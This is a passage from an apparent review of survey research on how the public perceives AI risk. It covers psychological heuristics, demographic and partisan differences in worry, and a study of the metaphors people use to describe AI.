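If the inferences are right, a system beyond human control should seem far riskier than a hiring algorithm. But the German respondents rated the two as about equally risky, and rated "AI destroys humanity" as less risky than either, at +42. Across all 71 statements, the expected likelihood of a scenario had no significant relation to its rated risk, so it is doubtful that respondents gave the more extreme scenarios lower ratings because they thought them unlikely. On average, though, they did lean towards thinking that AI will not destroy humanity (−20) and that it will make decisions about hiring and firing (+25).

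People may instead have been reporting how much they disliked each scenario. When Brauner and colleagues asked how positive or negative each one was, hiring decisions, loss of control and the destruction of humanity all scored between −43 and −46. People would probably not find a biased job rejection about as bad as the end of humanity if they weighed up the two, but they might score them similarly if they read each statement for a few seconds and disliked it.

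### The affect heuristic

According to the affect heuristic, people find it hard to estimate the risks and benefits of a technology, so they rely on their general feeling about it instead. Someone who likes the technology will judge it useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it will judge it useless and dangerous. In a classic 1994 study, Alhakami and Slovic found that people see fewer benefits in the technologies they consider risky. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes the same pattern for gene technology, nuclear energy and several other fields. The technologies themselves don't obviously explain this pattern, since a drug strong enough to cure a disease is often strong enough to cause harm.

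Brauner and colleagues found the same pattern for AI. Across the 71 statements, perceived risk and perceived benefit correlated at −0.52, so people saw less benefit in the scenarios they found riskier. Across respondents, the correlation was −0.64, so those who saw more benefit in AI generally saw less risk. Perceived benefit accounts for about 41% of the variation between people in perceived risk, far more than age or any personality trait in the study.

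These correlations fit the affect heuristic but don't prove it. "AI is misused by criminals" describes something both dangerous and useless to most people, however they feel about AI. A person who has used AI every day for two years may have learned that it helps her and rarely does harm, and her ratings would then reflect that experience. Brauner and colleagues only asked for ratings. To test whether feelings drive them, researchers could tell a random half of respondents about a new benefit of AI, say nothing about its risks, and see whether that half perceives less risk than the other.

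Many individual ratings also break the pattern. Respondents rated medical diagnosis the most useful scenario (+32) but still somewhat risky (+21), and they saw both benefit (+22) and risk (+36) in self-driving cars. They rated AI art traded for money as fairly safe (−11) but almost useless compared with the other scenarios (−38). A single feeling of like or dislike can't produce ratings like these. Marlene likes the software that gets her home by six and is very concerned about extinction. More than half of Gallup's respondents in 2026 said AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

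### Availability

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In their 1973 study, most people thought that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words like "kitchen" come to mind much more easily than words like "ask". If people judge dangers in the same way, vivid or recent cases will make similar ones seem more likely.

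Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply this to AI. In late August 2025, the press linked the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, to his conversations with a chatbot. Online searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, then rose. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low, even after the Center for AI Safety published its widely reported statement. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the story led people to think such deaths are more common than they may be.

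The search data can't establish that. A search shows that someone is curious or upset, and a mother may look up "AI regulation" because the story horrified her, while still thinking such a death very unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that the story drew interest because people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, as parents could here. The searches fit either explanation. Their message test, with 1,063 people, compared how well different themes mobilise the public (jobs and children did best, extinction worst), not how likely people thought each harm was. The paper also argues for a campaign strategy, so it deserves the same caution as the advocacy polls.

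Some of the polling fits availability better. Britons were more likely to pick AI from a list of causes of extinction than to name it unprompted, perhaps because it doesn't come to mind easily. If so, a year of headlines about AI agents breaking into companies should lead more people to name it unprompted, and pollsters could test this cheaply by repeating the open question.

Three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, suggest that dramatic warnings about AI's future do not distract people from its present harms, as some had worried they would. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, concern about current problems such as job loss and discrimination stayed high after participants read such warnings.

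### Personality, caution and minds in machines

There is only weak evidence that personality explains why people disagree about how dangerous a technology is. Brauner and colleagues found no significant relationship between perceived risk and either openness to experience (curiosity and a liking for novelty) or self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to handle challenges). More open people did expect more of the AI scenarios to come true (a correlation of 0.14). In a Turkish study by Kaya and colleagues (2022), cited by Brauner and colleagues, more agreeable people had less favourable attitudes to AI, though an unfavourable attitude need not mean a greater sense of danger.

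General risk aversion was no better a predictor. Brauner and colleagues expected cautious people to see more danger in AI, so they asked respondents how willing they are to take risks. The answers don't appear in their table of significant correlations, which includes correlations as small as 0.09, a size that would explain less than 1% of the differences between people. However, they used a single question, which is a crude way to measure a trait. Someone may also take risks on a motorcycle but not with her savings, so general caution may be the wrong thing to measure.

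Age and attitudes to technology mattered only a little. Older people saw more risk (0.20), while people who felt ready for new technology (−0.15) or for AI in particular (−0.18) saw less. Together, age, gender and the two kinds of readiness accounted for 5.9% of the differences in perceived risk.

Some of that 94% is noise, because each respondent rated a random 15 of the 71 statements. One person might have read mostly about surveillance and warfare and another about medicine and jokes, and no personality test could predict that random selection. The psychometric approach explains 82% of the variation between hazards partly because it averages over many people, which removes both the noise and the disagreements between individuals. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, identifies familiarity,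 trust and privacy as key factors, but it points to a lack of systematic research on how people form these perceptions.

People also tend to think that bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others. In their survey, Carbone and colleagues asked workers to compare their own risk from cybersecurity threats with that of people of the same age and expertise. On average, workers outside IT placed themselves 0.75 standard deviations below "equally at risk", and IT workers 1.46 below. Most people can't be safer than their equals, so many must have been wrong. In the German data, respondents similarly expected AI to destroy many jobs (+46) but not to threaten their own professional future (−18). This gap may be partly reasonable, because more than a fifth of the respondents were retired.

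Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as thought or feeling to nonhuman things, could plausibly raise worry about AI, because a machine with a mind of its own might turn against people. The German respondents did consider an AI with its own consciousness fairly risky (+51). But anthropomorphism could also lower worry, because a machine without a mind may seem unfit for work that requires one. Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and care workers. They correctly predicted differences between countries from which psychological traits people think a job needs and how far they think AI could have those traits. On this account, a patient who thinks doctors need compassion will be more at ease with an AI doctor if she believes AI can be compassionate.

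Neither result shows that people who see minds in machines worry more. In the German survey, people rated how risky a conscious AI would be, and someone can rate that risk highly while thinking that no AI will ever be conscious. Dong and Conway found a pattern between countries, which may not hold between people in the same country.

### Does worry come from ignorance?

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, propose that a lack of education about AI is one of the biggest causes of concern about existential risk. They present no data of their own, and two of them work for an AI company. Still, many people in the industry would probably agree with them, and the claim is testable. If it is true, people who know more about AI should worry less, and teaching people about AI should reassure them.

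The evidence that seems to link AI literacy to lower perceived risk comes from people's ratings of themselves. The German respondents who felt ready for AI saw slightly less risk in it, and Brauner and colleagues suggest that better AI literacy might therefore reduce perceived risk. But people who like AI use it more, and people who use it more feel competent, so the liking may come first. Self-ratings also measure confidence. *A double-edged impact of AI literacy* (2026) measures literacy by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence", and people can agree with that statement even if they can't do what it describes.

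None of these studies tests what respondents know about AI. Such a test would not be hard to give. In 2023, Pew Research Center asked Americans to identify AI in everyday situations, and only a fraction could. Comparing people's scores on such a quiz with how much they worry would test the claim better than any self-rating, but it would still show only a correlation. To find out whether learning about AI changes how much people worry, researchers would have to offer an AI course to a random half of a group.

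Occupation is a rough substitute for tested knowledge, because IT workers don't necessarily know much about AI. Carbone and colleagues sorted their 300 workers into four groups by how they rated the seven hazards. If knowledge reduced dread, the groups with a higher share of IT workers should have dreaded generative AI less, but there was no such trend. From most dread to least, the groups were 46%, 78%, 57% and 41% IT workers. The group with the highest share did find generative AI the most familiar. The groups overlap a good deal, so these comparisons are rough.

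Among AI experts, those who have read more about AI safety seem to worry more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts whether they were familiar with ideas such as scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided). Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Experts more familiar with safety ideas were also modestly less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). The experts rated their own familiarity, and worry may have led them to read about safety. But all of them know far more about AI than the public does, so ignorance of how AI works can't explain why some of them worry and others don't.

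People can also feel safe because they don't know about a danger. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that people can use generative AI competently without knowing about the potentially harmful ways in which companies develop it. Learning about these practices might give them new concerns.

In *Rating the Risks*, experts rated nuclear power and police work as much less risky than laypeople did, but rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier. Laypeople had overestimated some dangers and underestimated others, so the experts' knowledge didn't make them calmer in general. Someone who learns how AI works may likewise worry less about robots and more about algorithms that screen job applications.

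## Which groups worry more, and why?

In Brauner and colleagues' German study, age, gender and readiness for technology together explained only about 6% of the variation in how risky people found AI. Age and gender are therefore weak predictors of how worried any one person is. But group averages can differ by 10 or 20 points, and some of these gaps reverse when pollsters ask a slightly different question.

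In the UK Compass, one of the more detailed surveys for comparing groups, 69% of adults were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran the survey and describe the results in *What the UK public thinks about AI*. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults from its online panel between 27 November and 19 December 2025, including extra Black and Asian respondents and extra voters in closely fought constituencies. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population and excluded people who withheld their ethnicity or education, leaving a base of 2,774. The margin of error is 2.7 points. The researchers also advise campaigners on how to win support for regulation, so their interpretations deserve more caution than their percentages.

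### Gender

Women worry more than men in most surveys, but not by much. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports on a February survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years. Women were also more likely to think AI is advancing too quickly (68% vs. 58%). In the UK survey, women were 10 points more likely to be concerned and about half as likely to be excited (13% vs. 25%). *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, in which 51% of women and 45% of men chose one of the top two of five answers when asked how risky AI will be for society.

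Women may be more negative about AI than men because men use it more and have got used to it. However, Pew Research Center found that women were still more negative in 2026, after the gap in chatbot use had narrowed. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot, compared with 50% and 47% in 2026. This is only a rough test, because men are still more likely to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%) and to say that chatbots help their productivity (35% against 25%), so they may be getting more out of them. A lack of expertise is a poorer explanation, since Pew has found similar gender differences among AI experts.

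Women may also worry more about particular harms. Of all the risks in the UK survey, children's safety had the largest gender gap, at 14 points. None of these surveys reports whether men and women who are equally worried about children's safety also feel the same about AI in general.

### Why do polls disagree about age?

In the UK survey, 78% of people aged 55 and over were concerned, compared with 63% of 18- to 24-year-olds and 58% of those aged 35 to 44. The AP-NORC poll of October 2026 seems to contradict this, because Americans under 30 expressed more concern than those aged 60 or older.

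The two polls almost certainly asked different things. UK respondents said whether they were concerned or excited about AI's future. The "concern" in the AP-NORC poll was probably about speed, because the Los Angeles Times mentions the age difference directly after the results on whether AI is developing too fast, though it gives only one sentence and no percentages. The polls also differ in country and year. American surveys that asked other questions help show how much the results depend on the question.

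| Question | Survey | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI's future? | *What the UK public thinks about AI*, Nov–Dec 2025 | 63% (18–24) | 78% (55+) |
| More concerned than excited? | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 47% (18–29) | 56% (65+) |
| More concerned than excited? | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 55% (18–29) | 59% (65+) |
| Highly risky for society? | Eom and colleagues, Oct 2025 | 57% (18–25) | 44% (65+) |
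| Negative for society over 20 years? | Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | 48% (18–29) | 37% (50+) |
| Negative for the US over 10 years? | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 47% (18–29) | 30% (65+) |

Older people are more likely to be concerned when a question asks them to weigh concern against excitement, while younger people are more likely to expect harm when a question asks only about harm. Pew's June 2025 survey and the Wisconsin survey found opposite age patterns in the same country four months apart, so the choice of question can reverse the result without a difference in country.

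Older people have been more likely than younger people to say they are "more concerned than excited" about AI, probably because they are rarely excited about it. A 70-year-old who is mildly worried and not at all excited will give that answer, while a 22-year-old who is very worried but also loves making music with AI may answer "equally". In Pew's 2021 survey, 25% of adults under 30 were more excited than concerned, against 11% of those 65 and over. By 2026, those shares had fallen to 11% and 4%. Over the same five years, the share of young adults more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 55%, which closed most of the gap with the oldest group.

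Even so, young people do not consistently appear more worried than older people when polls ask about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 61% to 65% of every age group said AI is advancing too quickly. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely to say so than voters under 30. In a late May poll by YouGov (2026), 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. AP-NORC's result differs from these three. Young people may have become more alarmed by October, or the difference may come from AP-NORC's sample or wording. Its exact age figures would help settle this.

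The usual explanation for young people's pessimism about AI is that they worry about jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for employment, compared with 50% of those 65 and over. Quinnipiac University also found that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs. However, CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job cuts.

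Fear for one's own job doesn't fit the pattern well either. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of adults under 30 were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 44% of 30- to 49-year-olds. Yet the younger group was slightly more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country.

Younger and older adults differ more over AI's effect on the environment than over its effect on jobs. In the summer survey, 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm environmental protection, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. Part of this 32-point gap arises because more of the older group were unsure (23%, compared with 5% of the younger group), but the gap is still about 25 points when unsure respondents are excluded. Concerns about data centers and climate change may therefore explain much of young people's view of AI, although Annenberg didn't ask them for their reasons.

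### Education and use of AI

In the UK, 25% of graduates were excited about AI, compared with 15% of people whose schooling ended at GCSEs (exams usually taken at 16) or earlier. Graduates were also less likely to be concerned, at 63% compared with 72% of non-graduates. This 9-point gap is nearly as large as the 10-point gender gap, which the UK researchers treat as important, yet they conclude that education does not meaningfully reduce worry.

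The Wisconsin survey supports their conclusion better than their own data do. About 48% of Americans with a high school education or less called AI highly risky for society, as did 49% of the middle education group and 48% of college graduates. Graduates were more likely to see large benefits (28%, against 21% of the least educated group). As with age, the surveys' results may differ because their questions did. If education makes people more hopeful without making them less fearful, fewer graduates will lean toward "concerned" when asked to weigh the two feelings.

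Attitudes differ more between people who use AI and people who don't. In the UK, 31% of people who had used AI were excited about it, compared with 11% of those who had not. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. These differences might suggest that using AI reassures people.

On two of Annenberg's other questions, however, heavy users were about as pessimistic as non-users: jobs (57% and 58% expected a negative impact) and privacy (69% and 68%). They were much more hopeful about medical research and education. A bookkeeper who uses AI daily may well find it helpful and also see more clearly than her neighbours that it can do her job.

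Worry can also keep people from using AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, majorities of non-users cited privacy and possible inaccuracy as reasons for avoiding chatbots, although lack of interest was the most common major reason. Changes over time are also evidence against the idea that using AI greatly reduces worry. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, while the share who were more concerned than excited barely changed (51% to 52%). Other events could have raised worry while use lowered it. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys and asked about their AI use each time, so it could check whether people who started using AI between March and June became less pessimistic.

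The UK researchers go further and suggest that many people are scared because they understand AI. They base this partly on an "AI Literacy Index", which they say measures demonstrated understanding. But according to their methods section, the index is another self-rating, the average of nine five-point ratings of how familiar people are with AI's concepts, risks and outcomes. The data show that familiarity and worry often go together, but not that understanding AI causes worry.

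### Do attitude groups predict more than demographics?

The UK researchers argue that people's outlook on AI matters more than their age, gender or education. They point out that a 55-year-old woman and a 25-year-old man can be equally anxious about AI. They therefore used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer questions in similar ways. The idea came from Yale University's *Six Americas*, which has long divided Americans by their attitudes to climate change. The UK analysis produced six groups.

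| Group | Share of adults | Have used AI | Concerned | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 81% | 27% | Mostly men, many in tech |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 83% | 46% | Young, trust government more than most |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 82% | 81% | Highly educated, leaning Green |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 44% | 62% | Often unsure what they feel |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 52% | 97% | Older, mostly women, very distrustful |
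| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 31% | 83% | Two-thirds aged 55 or over |

Concern ranges from 27% to 97% across these groups, while no gap by age, gender or education in the same survey exceeds 20 points. But this comparison is circular, because the researchers built the groups from people's answers about concern, excitement, trust, the pace of AI and who gains from it. Groups sorted partly by concern are bound to differ in concern. For the same reason, being an Alarmed Populist doesn't explain why someone worries, since her worried answers helped place her in that group.

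Differences between the groups are more informative when they concern something the researchers did not use to build the groups, such as voting. The right-wing party Reform UK had the support of 40% of Disengaged Traditionalists, compared with 23% of all respondents. The Greens had the support of 40% of Pragmatic Sceptics, compared with 16% overall. Demographics could account for some of this. White respondents, for example, were about three times as likely as ethnic minority respondents to favour Reform. The researchers say their groups predict better than "any single demographic variable", but that is an easy test for groups built from many answers. A fairer test would be to predict votes from age, gender, education, ethnicity and region together, and then see whether adding the groups improves the prediction.

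The circularity is partial for policy views, because wanting strong regulation is not the same as being worried or distrusting companies. But these attitudes are close enough that the groups would probably predict support for strong regulation well, no matter how the groups had formed.

Three groups in the table use AI at almost the same rate, but one is mostly unworried and another is mostly worried. The size of that difference comes from how people were sorted into groups, but the result still shows that millions of British people use AI and fear it, and that using AI doesn't determine what a person thinks of it.

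### Economic position and ethnicity

The UK researchers also say that economic position predicts attitudes to AI better than the usual demographics, but most of their evidence is about economic beliefs. For instance, 68% of respondents thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10% thought it would benefit the working or middle class. People's actual position seems to matter less. The professional, managerial and administrative grades make up 72% of Pragmatic Sceptics, the highest share of any group, and 48% of Disengaged Traditionalists, the lowest, yet the two groups are almost equally concerned.

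Americans with higher incomes are more supportive of AI research. In the Wisconsin survey, 46% of people earning under $35,000 supported industry funding for it, compared with 68% of those earning $200,000 or more. But people can support AI research and still worry about it, and Eom and colleagues don't break down perceived risk by income. Resentment about who profits from AI may be a source of worry, but showing whether income, job or beliefs about fairness matter would require a survey that measured each separately.

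In the UK, ethnic minority respondents were more excited about AI than White British respondents (30% against 17%) and less concerned about deepfakes (72% against 87%). They were also more likely to have used AI (80% against 57%). The published comparison doesn't adjust for age or city living, although young people and city dwellers are generally more excited about AI.

Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in Pew Research Center's February survey in which more people expected AI to affect them positively (41%) than negatively (20%). They remained more optimistic after Pew adjusted for gender, age, income and education, so those factors don't fully explain the difference. Chatbot use, which Pew did not adjust for, could still be connected with it, since seven in ten Asian adults use chatbots, compared with roughly half or fewer of other adults. The figures also cover only English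 speakers. Despite their optimism about their own lives, about six in ten or more Asian Americans said AI is advancing too quickly, similar to White and Hispanic adults.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Republicans and Democrats worry about AI almost equally. In Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited. In the Wisconsin survey, 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats called AI highly risky for society. Annenberg found a slightly larger gap in the summer of 2026, when 36% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats expected AI to be bad for the country.

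In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI is developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did. Most people in both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. The parties disagreed more about other goals, with Republicans giving more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

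Other polls also show both agreement and disagreement between the parties. A May poll by Fox News (2026) found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favoured putting the public interest first in AI regulation. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. In Annenberg's summer survey, majorities of both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the share was much larger among Democrats (80%) than Republicans (58%).

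Annenberg's spring and summer surveys give no sign that AI is becoming more partisan. The gap between the parties narrowed from 24 to 22 points on regulation, from 18 to 15 on opposition to local data centers, and from 7 to 5 on AI's overall impact. Changes this small could be due to chance.

The question of whether AI is moving too fast may have become more partisan later. In May, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought it was, and its next poll found 71% and 66%. Those gaps of 9 and 5 points are much smaller than the roughly 25 points AP-NORC found. By October, President Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI down, so some Republicans may have treated the question as one about him. However, YouGov and AP-NORC use different samples and wording, and one poll can't establish a trend. If AP-NORC repeats the question and finds the same gap, the evidence that partisanship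 has increased will be much stronger.

People answer along party lines when a pollster names politicians. In a survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Annenberg presents AI as relatively unpolarised because this was the smallest gap among the eight issues, but 65 points is still a very large gap.

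In Britain, people who have stopped supporting Labour are much more concerned about AI than those who have stayed. The UK researchers describe AI anxiety as "reshaping the electoral map", although they accept that it is not the only cause. Since only a low single-digit percentage of respondents named AI as an important issue, it seems unlikely that many people left Labour over it. They may have become unhappy with how things are going in general, which made them gloomier about both Labour and AI.

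### Trust and cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has proposed that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. He calls this cultural cognition. A person's opinion of climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she could lose friends if it differs from theirs. The hypothesis predicts that people with different values will disagree about a risk, and that the disagreement will often be wider among people who know more, because they are better at finding arguments for their own side.

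If party is a rough stand-in for values, the first prediction fails for AI so far, because Democrats and Republicans rate its risk to society almost identically. The hypothesis could still hold if views on AI haven't yet become a marker of party identity and people will divide once their leaders do. AP-NORC's result would fit that explanation. But the hypothesis would then be compatible with both agreement and disagreement, so it needs a more demanding test.

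Changes in trust may help explain why the partisan gap in concern about AI has shifted. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in 2024 that the US government would regulate AI effectively. By 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, this had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. Distrust of AI companies was nearly equal in 2024, at 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats, but by 2026 it was 53% among Republicans and 65% among Democrats. Republicans had also been more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life since 2021, but that difference had disappeared by June 2025.

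This is consistent with people following their own side, but also with voters simply considering who is in charge. A Democrat who wants strict rules has good reason to lose confidence when a president who opposes such rules takes office, even if she feels no group loyalty. Worry may also rise as trust falls, because a dangerous technology is more frightening when nobody reliable is supervising it.

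Trust in science is linked more closely to the benefits people expect from AI than to the risks they see. Eom and colleagues grouped people by how much they accept science as a source of knowledge and guidance. Among those with high acceptance, 37% thought large benefits from AI were likely, compared with 18% of those with low acceptance. The shares who saw high risk were much closer, at 48% and 53%, and the middle group had the lowest share (44%).

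None of these surveys tested the second prediction of cultural cognition. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's values directly, quiz them about AI, and check whether values divide high scorers more than low scorers in their views on AI. Until then, cultural cognition doesn't explain well why some Americans worry about AI today, though it plausibly explains how the parties might come to disagree about it.

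### Experts and other countries

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web (2026) describes, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts may see benefits that others miss, but people who are hopeful about AI are also more likely to make a career of it, and many experts earn their living from it. Familiarity alone probably can't explain the 39-point gap, because even among heavy AI users in Annenberg's survey, only 29% expected a positive impact on the country.

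The figure also measures hope rather than worry. An expert can expect AI to cure diseases and still think there is a serious chance it will escape human control.

Differences between countries are harder to explain. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Americans therefore seem unusually worried. Wealth, trust in government and experience with automation could all contribute, but a ranking of countries can't separate their effects.

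Among people who took a side, 78% of British respondents and 83% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The UK survey's overall figure for concern, 69%, was higher than Pew's, but the two are hard to compare because Pew let respondents say they were equally concerned and excited, and 38% did. In the UK survey, at most 12% fell outside the concerned and excited groups. Similar shares in the two countries, 65% in Britain and 63% in the United States, said AI is moving too fast.

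## What do people compare AI to when asked?

Most people compare AI to something ordinary when they choose the comparison themselves. Cheng and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...", and the most common answers were tools, brains and search engines. Few people mentioned gods or thieves. An open question can bring up ideas that a pollster wouldn't have thought to list, but researchers then have to decide how to group thousands of differently worded answers.

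### Sorting 12,000 answers

Cheng and colleagues recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They told participants that accuracy didn't matter, because they wanted to know how people think about AI, not how well they understand it. To keep out answers written by chatbots, they disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that closely resembled those ChatGPT gave when asked the same question 100 times. About 11,800 answers remained.

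To group the answers, the researchers first used a language model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "an encyclopedia" ends up close to "a library" and far from "a wise old friend". A second program then sorted answers that were close together into 50 groups, which covered about 80% of the answers. The researchers read these groups and merged those that expressed the same idea, which reduced the 50 groups to 20. For example, they combined a group about stringing ideas together with one about a chef mixing ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". Finally, they added each leftover answer to the nearest group if it was similar enough, which left about one answer in ten without a group.

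| Metaphor | Share of answers | Example | Change, May 2023 to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A calculator or a hammer | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | An external brain that helps solve problems | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Google, but pretending to be human | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | A personal assistant who sometimes makes mistakes | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | A robot that tries to think | Rose |
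| Computer | 7% | Software that processes data very well | Fell |
| Genie | 4% | The genie in *Aladdin*, who obeys whatever the consequences | No clear change |
| Teacher | 3% | A professor who always has the answer | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | A genius friend without much emotional capacity | Rose |
| God | 1% | A deity that knows everything | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | Someone who traces another artist's work | No clear change |

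The remaining groups include libraries, mirrors, children and animals. The thief group has only 57 answers, or about five a month, so a real change in its popularity could easily have gone unnoticed.

The groups are based on what people compare AI to, which indicates little about whether they like it. In the "folklore" group, one participant compared AI to a fairy godmother and another to the Antichrist. The "future shaper" group (5%) includes both Edison's light bulb and a runaway train that might crash into our towns. In the god group, one participant called AI the biggest threat to our existence apart from nuclear proliferation. Adding up the groups with frightening names would therefore give a poor estimate of how many people find AI frightening.

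The percentages also represent young, educated internet users better than the country as a whole. Cheng and colleagues call their sample nationally representative, but people aged 65 and over made up less than 3% of it in nearly every month, though they are more than a fifth of American adults. About two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, far above the national figure.

### Scoring "AI is a teacher"

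Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like each metaphor makes AI sound, using a language model that predicts missing words. They hid the word "AI" in answers such as "AI is a teacher" and had the model estimate how likely different words were to fill the gap. In this example, the model should give "he" and "she" a higher probability than "it", because "She is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher".

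The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and a metaphor counts as human-like if its score is above zero. If the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.30 and "it" a probability of 0.05, the score is log(0.30/0.05) = log 6, or about 1.8. For "AI is a hammer", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.40, which gives log 0.05, or about −3.0, so it doesn't count as human-like.

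The method measures how English speakers use a word, which can differ from what the participant believes. Someone who calls AI a thief because it copies artists' drawings will probably get a human-like score, but she may still think of AI as a program and of the company that trained it as the real thief.

The researchers scored each answer for warmth using lists of words that people associate with being warm or cold. They averaged the numbers for the warm words and subtracted the average for the cold words, which gives a direction from cold to warm. Each answer's score, between −1 and 1, measures how closely its own numbers point in that direction. They scored competence the same way, using words associated with being competent or incompetent. "A wise old friend" scored as warm and competent, and "shoddy thief" as cold and incompetent. Most answers scored as warm and competent.

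An answer can score as warm even when it expresses fear. One participant compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but might suddenly bite. This answer scored as warm, presumably because of words like "gentle" and "loving".

### Are people's metaphors becoming more human?

Over the 16 months of the study, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to assistants, teachers and friends, and less often to computers and search engines.

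The 41% increase may be small in absolute terms. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 is a 40% increase, but the answers would be only slightly warmer.

Different people also took part each month, and the racial mix changed. White participants made up 74% of the sample in May 2023 and 56% in February 2024, and Cheng and colleagues found that white participants use fewer human-like metaphors than others do. This could explain part of the 34% increase in human-like metaphors, but to explain all of it, non-white participants would have to use them nearly five times as often as white participants, which is implausible. So the trend is probably real, at least among people who use Prolific. More people were talking to chatbots by 2024, which may be why fewer participants thought of AI as a search engine, but the study can't confirm that.

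In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction fell during roughly the same period, but two trends over a year and a half are very weak evidence that friendlier metaphors reduced concern. Cheng and colleagues don't seem to have published any later data, so it is unclear whether people's metaphors became less friendly when concern rose again in 2025.

### Which groups use which metaphors?

Women and non-binary people described AI in more human-like terms than men did, but also as less warm and less competent, and they trusted it less. They were more likely to choose "robot" or "genie", while men were more likely to choose "teacher", "search engine" or "computer". Among all participants, human-like metaphors were associated with slightly more trust. The gender difference went the other way, which is possible because a human-like image can be either a friend or a menacing robot.

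Non-white participants trusted AI more than white participants did and were more willing to use it. They also used warmer metaphors and more often compared AI to genies and gods, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine.

Older participants also trusted AI more, which seems to conflict with the polls showing that older people are more often concerned. But "older" in this study mostly means over 37, and hardly any participants were of retirement age. The older half chose "friend" more often, while the younger half chose "search engine", "mirror" and "child" more often. Cheng and colleagues suggest that older people may be more curious about AI companions, but they say more research is needed.

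### What a metaphor can predict

Participants whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm or competent trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Those who compared it to a brain or a god also trusted it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it much less. The researchers measured trust by asking whether AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use. They measured willingness by asking whether participants would do things like depend on AI's decisions or share their feelings with it.

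Metaphors only modestly improve predictions of people's trust in AI and willingness to use it. Participants' AI use, their demographics and the date account for 12% of the differences in trust. Adding which of the 20 metaphors a person chose explains another 3 percentage points, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explains another 6, for a total of 21%. For willingness to use AI, the same three steps account for 10%, 2 points and 5 points.

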